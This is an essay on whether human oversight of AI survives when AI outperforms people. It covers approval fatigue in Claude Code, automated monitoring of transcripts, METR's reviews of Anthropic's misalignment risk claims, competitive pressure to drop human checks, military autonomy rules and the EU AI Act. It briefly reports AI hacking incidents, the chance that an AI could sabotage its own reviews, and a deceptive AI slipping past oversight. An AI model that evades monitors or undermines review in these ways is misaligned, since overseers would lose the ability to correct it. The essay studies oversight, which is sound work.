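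One reason to keep people involved is that they may catch mistakes a second AI model would repeat. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with an AI's (0.41) than two AI models' errors did with each other (0.60).

The raters in all three studies were recruited online, and specialists might do better. But every task needed a trustworthy answer key, which a ten-year strategy does not have. Research on oversight mostly covers questions that someone can already answer.

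### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Claude Code used to ask users before running most commands, and users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue". The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since most commands are safe, so Anthropic tested what happened when a command was unsafe.

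During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission request that had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved. It allowed six that testers refused.

Human review would have added little to auto mode. If either a person or auto mode could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. People did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, catching only 5% of them, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. They also grew less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

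The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the results while making auto mode the default, and gave no figures for how many safe commands either side would have blocked. Still, these problems don't easily explain such a large gap.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they want something else, but the agent needs that information too.

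Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. Part of the increase in interruptions probably occurs because users who no longer get approval requests have to interrupt to object. The figures do not show how many interruptions caught real errors.

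### Nobody can read millions of records

After finding the first three hacking incidents, Anthropic staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR when they noticed that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some relevant ones. The missed transcripts included the fourth incident. Anthropic then used software to search 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. A person who spent one minute on each of those 9.2 million would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read them.

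The wider search found no other case as serious. But Claude was reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, and it could have missed an incident because of a weakness it shared with them. People decided what to search and prepared records for outsiders, which exposed a gap the automated search had left.

### An outside check on a claim about risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the kind of judgement that no scoring rule can settle. It argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit the harm. The first clear proof that this argument is wrong could be a disaster.

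METR reviewed Anthropic's report from outside the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

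That correction is useful even though both sides reached the same conclusion, because reassurance based on a model's limited ability weakens as models improve. The reviewers did not need to be able to build Claude to see that the argument relied on its limited ability.

The check was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

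METR has disagreed with Anthropic on related questions too. In May, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In November, with much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers were clearly not just approving Anthropic's claims. It is harder to tell whether they were right, because a year without a catastrophe would be consistent with either low or moderate risk.

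Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

More staff and stricter rules could fix much of that. Cotra (2026) points out a harder problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Even a fully independent reviewer would then have to rely on judgement that outsiders cannot easily check.

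### How optimists and pessimists read this

The optimistic reading is that people can supervise an AI without matching its abilities. They make different mistakes from AI models, and showing them evidence without a verdict can help them catch mistakes that models miss. Automated checks can handle routine actions and leave people with fewer, larger questions. Jain and colleagues add that people remain the authority on what they want, and that an AI that could sabotage its own reviews should not be the only reviewer. METR's work shows that outsiders can find weak points in a difficult argument when they have time and access.

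Pessimists can answer that people already miss most dangerous commands, which are far simpler than a strategy, and that help from AI tends to make people repeat the AI's errors. In the oversight games, oversight succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew. Reviewers of strategies and risk reports also rarely learn whether they were right, so they have little chance to improve or to notice that they have fallen behind.

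The pessimists have the better evidence on whether people can check an AI by approving its actions one at a time. Checking larger judgements depends heavily on whether people and AI can break them into pieces that someone can check. Shi and colleagues hope that AI could help by supplying evidence, tests and smaller tasks. So far, dividing up the work has helped people understand long documents but has not helped them catch a deceptive AI.

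## Can human authority survive when it costs performance?

People can keep authority over an AI that outperforms them if they set its limits beforehand and can shut it down. Approving each of its moves is harder to sustain, because a side that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. Stock-market regulators dealt with a similar problem by imposing the same checks on every broker. Governments have not agreed on comparable checks for weapons.

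### The pressure to drop the human step

Suppose two rivals use the same AI, and each has a person who must approve its actions. If the approvals slow the AI down or make its choices worse, either side can gain an advantage by dropping them. The other side must then drop them too or lose more often. Both can end up with an unsupervised AI even if neither wanted one.

In a hypothetical contest, sides A and B divide 100 points according to performance, so equal performers get 50 each. If one side keeps the human step and the other drops it, the first gets 40 and the second gets 60. But an unsupervised AI sometimes causes accidents that a person would have stopped, and these lower its owner's score by 4 points on average.

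| | B keeps the human step | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the human step | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 56 |
| A drops it | A 56, B 40 | A 46, B 46 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 6 more points by dropping the step, whatever the other does. So both drop it and get 46 points each, although they would each have got 50 if both had kept it.

The outcome depends on s, the points a side loses by keeping the human step against a rival without one, and L, the average loss from accidents the step would have prevented. A side gains by dropping the step only if s is greater than L. If L were 15 points instead of 4, each side would do better to keep the step whatever the other did. As long as the person improves the AI's play more than the delay hurts it, s is negative and nobody has a competitive reason to remove them.

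L includes only losses to the side making the choice. If each unsupervised AI also did 20 points of damage to bystanders, the table would not change and both sides would still drop the step.

The argument also assumes that the rivals meet only once and that nobody punishes them. If they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to drop the step permanently if the other does. A would then gain 6 points now and lose 4 in every later round, so A has no reason to drop the step if there is at least a 60% chance of another round after each one. A regulator could achieve the same with a fine, but if inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed 12 points. Both remedies require someone to notice the breach, which is difficult because an action that a person considered carefully can look the same from outside as one that nobody checked.

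### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

US brokers once let some clients send orders straight to stock exchanges without checking them first, partly because checks took time. In 2009 the research firm Aite Group estimated that this "naked access" accounted for 38% of US share trading. A broker that insisted on checks risked losing its fastest clients to one that did not. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its Market Access Rule, which requires every broker with access to an exchange to test orders against preset limits before sending them. Because all of them must do this, none loses clients just for having checks.

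The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician updating Knight's order-routing software had missed one of the eight servers. That server still held old code, unused since 2003, which kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. Knight's system traded 397 million shares in response to 212 customer orders.

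People were present and could have intervened. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading went wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

A working limit could have stopped the trading before anyone found the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.7 billion. The software was not AI, but a faster or cleverer system would have left people even less time to react.

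This case supports the reply that errors can cost more than delay. Investors had to rescue Knight within days, and the SEC's $12 million fine was small by comparison. But firms often learn how large L is only after an accident. A firm that goes ten years without one may conclude that its checks waste time.

EU rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more specific about when and how trading must stop. Firms must cap the price, size and number of their orders, and must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated person turns it back on.

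Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, it would lose less than $1 million in five seconds, but another $50 million if a person then took five minutes to decide. The automatic switch-off avoids this second loss by stopping trading first, which gives people time to think. None of these controls requires a person who can trade better than the algorithm.

### Centaurs and minotaurs in war

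Military planners borrowed the idea of the centaur from freestyle chess. Scharre (2015), a US defence analyst, used "centaur warfighting" for teams that combine the strengths of people and machines. An article that Scharre's think tank shared that year quotes Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, on the chess tournament that the amateurs Cramton and Stephen won in 2005. Their win is weak evidence of whether a human commander improves on a military AI.

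Scharre's case rests only partly on performance. In a 2016 article, *Centaur Warfighting*, he separated three human roles: operating the weapon, making moral judgements about its use, and acting as a fail-safe if it goes wrong. Only the operator needs to improve on the machine's performance. Someone can decide that a target isn't worth the civilian deaths without aiming better than a computer.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect AI to direct teams of people in war, instead of people directing machines. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, rather than the centaur, which has a human head on an animal's body. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, they argue that AI is better at the thinking involved in war than robots are at replacing human bodies. For example, an AI might follow hundreds of sensors at once, while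 no robot can search a house as well as a soldier. They conclude that teams of people led by AI will probably beat teams of robots led by people.

If they are right, an army that insisted on human commanders would be at a disadvantage, so the competitive pressure applies to command itself. But this is their prediction, and no army can test it the way chess players can test an engine. They also underrate an enemy who looks for the AI's weaknesses, as KataGo's opponents did in Go. If a whole army took orders from the same AI, an enemy who found a weakness could use it against every unit.

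Humans could also keep authority at a higher level while AI directs soldiers. A government could choose the war's aims, forbid certain targets and decide when to stop fighting, while an AI told each squad where to go. Soldiers could still refuse an obviously unlawful order, but they would often lack the information to question one that merely looked strange.

### What US weapons policy asks of a commander

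The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012 and took its present form in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Under that paper's reading, a person can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, and need not control it by hand.

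The Pentagon distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the first two to more familiar terms:

| Pentagon category | Familiar term | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects the targets |
| Operator-supervised | Human on the loop | Watches and can halt the weapon |
| Autonomous | – | Decides beforehand where and how to use it |

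The policy already makes exceptions where requiring a human step would hurt performance most. Weapons that select their own targets generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. But the policy exempts some supervised systems that protect bases and vehicles from sudden attacks, when waiting for a person could leave those bases or vehicles destroyed. It also excludes cyber weapons, so it does not apply to hacking agents like those that make their first repair within minutes.

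Pressure to move faster grew in 2026. On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. An expert told Breaking Defense that they saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, and noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update.

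In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 2027 and that its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or using cheap weapons to destroy expensive ones. That goal favours large numbers of drones, and because one person can approve only so many attacks, it creates pressure to require less human approval, though this doesn't show that the Pentagon has given up human judgement.

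Congress may write the existing standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keep people ultimately responsible for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgement would look like. Such a law could remain in force even if people had only a few seconds to make each decision.

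CSIS identifies another gap in the directive, which mainly covers weapons even though the software that finds targets and assigns weapons to them may make the more important choices. A person could approve every missile and still have no real say if the software had already filtered what they saw. CSIS therefore wants the rules to treat the whole chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

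The June memorandum also affects who can stop a military AI. Contracts under it must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* notes that a company could not withdraw its model even if it had safety concerns. There is a good argument for this, since no army wants a supplier to switch off its equipment during a battle. But the supplier may be the first to learn of a dangerous fault, so the rule is safe only if commanders hear about such faults quickly and act on them.

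### Can rivals agree to keep people in control?

A shared rule would remove the disadvantage of keeping a person involved if the main rivals accepted it. In November 2026, the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention decides by consensus, so a single country can block it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

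Delegates instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding agreement. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *No weapon, technology or method of war*).

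The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. They could make a treaty among themselves, as countries did with landmines, but it would not remove their disadvantage against powers that did not join. In the terms of the payoff table, A would have promised to keep the human step without any promise from B.

A treaty's requirements would also affect whether anyone could enforce it. Inspectors can hardly tell whether an operator thought for ten seconds before approving an attack. They have a better chance of proving that a weapon attacked people when the rules allowed it to attack only vehicles, or that it operated outside a permitted area. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed limits of this kind, which restrict the weapon in advance and do not depend on an operator making better decisions than the weapon does.

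Britain has proposed a broader agreement on AI. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI systems and called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
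- Developers inform governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The aims of openness and independent checks fit the pressure argument best, because companies and countries can hold each other to a promise only if they can see who breaks it. The aim of stepping in will be harder to meet. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute told Burnham that no known method ensures an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend. To step in, people would need to detect failures that developers could not prevent.

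The announcement is a proposal, not an agreement. It sets no penalties and does not cover what would happen if a major country refused to join. The institute plans to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Those details may show whether "control" means approving an AI's actions, restricting them or being able to stop it.

### When oversight becomes an excuse

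Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, reject its output and stop it. Two qualified people generally have to confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it. The Act exempts military systems.

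Most of these requirements were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delays them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. If the system harms someone, the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that their proposed oversight works. Both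 claims would then be subject to democratic review.

The evidence on routine review supports Green. Most bail judges did worse when they overrode an algorithm than the algorithm would have done alone, and testers of Claude Code approved most of its dangerous commands. His criticism applies less strongly to limits and stop controls, which Article 14 also partly covers. People can also explain decisions to those affected or hear appeals, even if they rarely make the decisions more accurate.

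Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could therefore train its staff, install a stop button and still have reviewers who approve almost everything. Regulators could test for this by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If the reviewers fail, the company should have to change the system or stop using it, because an additional reviewer may approve the same errors.

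### Which kinds of oversight still work?

The main designs ask very different things of a person:

| Design | What the person must do | Once the human edge is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Judge every choice before it takes effect | Usually fails |
| Sampling afterwards | Recognise bad results in a selection of cases | Works if people can check results and undo damage |
| Setting limits in advance | Decide which losses, targets or actions are unacceptable | Works if software can enforce the limits |
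| Holding the power to stop | Notice trouble and accept the cost of stopping | Works if harm builds slowly enough |
| Keeping skills through practice | Regularly do the work without AI | Helps the other designs, but does not restore the edge |

Requiring a person to approve each action slows the AI down, and a reviewer with no edge over the AI no longer makes up for the delay. Competition then gives the owner a reason to remove the reviewer or rush them until they approve everything. Human approval still makes sense for rare, irreversible actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, where wrongly approving is far worse than wrongly refusing and waiting usually does little harm by comparison.

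Checking a random sample of cases doesn't slow the AI down, so there is less competitive pressure to drop the checks. Suppose an AI misbehaves in one case in 100. Someone who checks 300 random cases and recognises every problem has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half of the problems, the chance falls to 78%, which is still useful. But if the AI misbehaves in one case in 1,000, even a perfect checker has only a 26% chance.

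Limits are the most durable form of human authority, because people can set them without predicting the AI's next move. A fund can decide how much it is prepared to lose, and an army can restrict a weapon to one area for one hour. Software then enforces the decision at full speed. But limits don't protect against dangers nobody foresaw, and an AI may find harmful actions that stay within them. They also reduce performance whenever the best move lies outside them, so rivals may be tempted to loosen them, which is why the market rules apply to every broker.

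The power to stop requires less skill than an override. To override an AI well, a person has to know a better move. To stop it, they only have to judge whether the danger justifies the interruption. If stopping costs C and the disaster would cost H, stopping pays when

chance of disaster > C / H

If an interruption costs $1 million and a disaster $100 million, a person should stop the AI whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. Someone whose alarms were false 49 times out of 50 would still save money, because 50 interruptions would cost $50 million and prevent a $100 million loss. Competition raises the cost of each interruption, since rivals gain ground while the AI is stopped. Owners may therefore discourage people from using a stop button long before anyone removes it. As Knight's staff found, the button also needs to be simple enough to use before anyone understands the fault. Some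 failures happen so fast that only an automatic trigger can stop them.

Practice keeps people able to do the work while the AI is off, which makes them more willing to switch it off. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that constant autopilot use was eroding their skills. The pilots needed to fly only well enough to land the plane, even if the autopilot flew more smoothly. The same standard could apply to a security team or a trading desk. But practice takes time and brings no visible benefit until something fails. A company under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut it early, so regulators may have to require it of every company.
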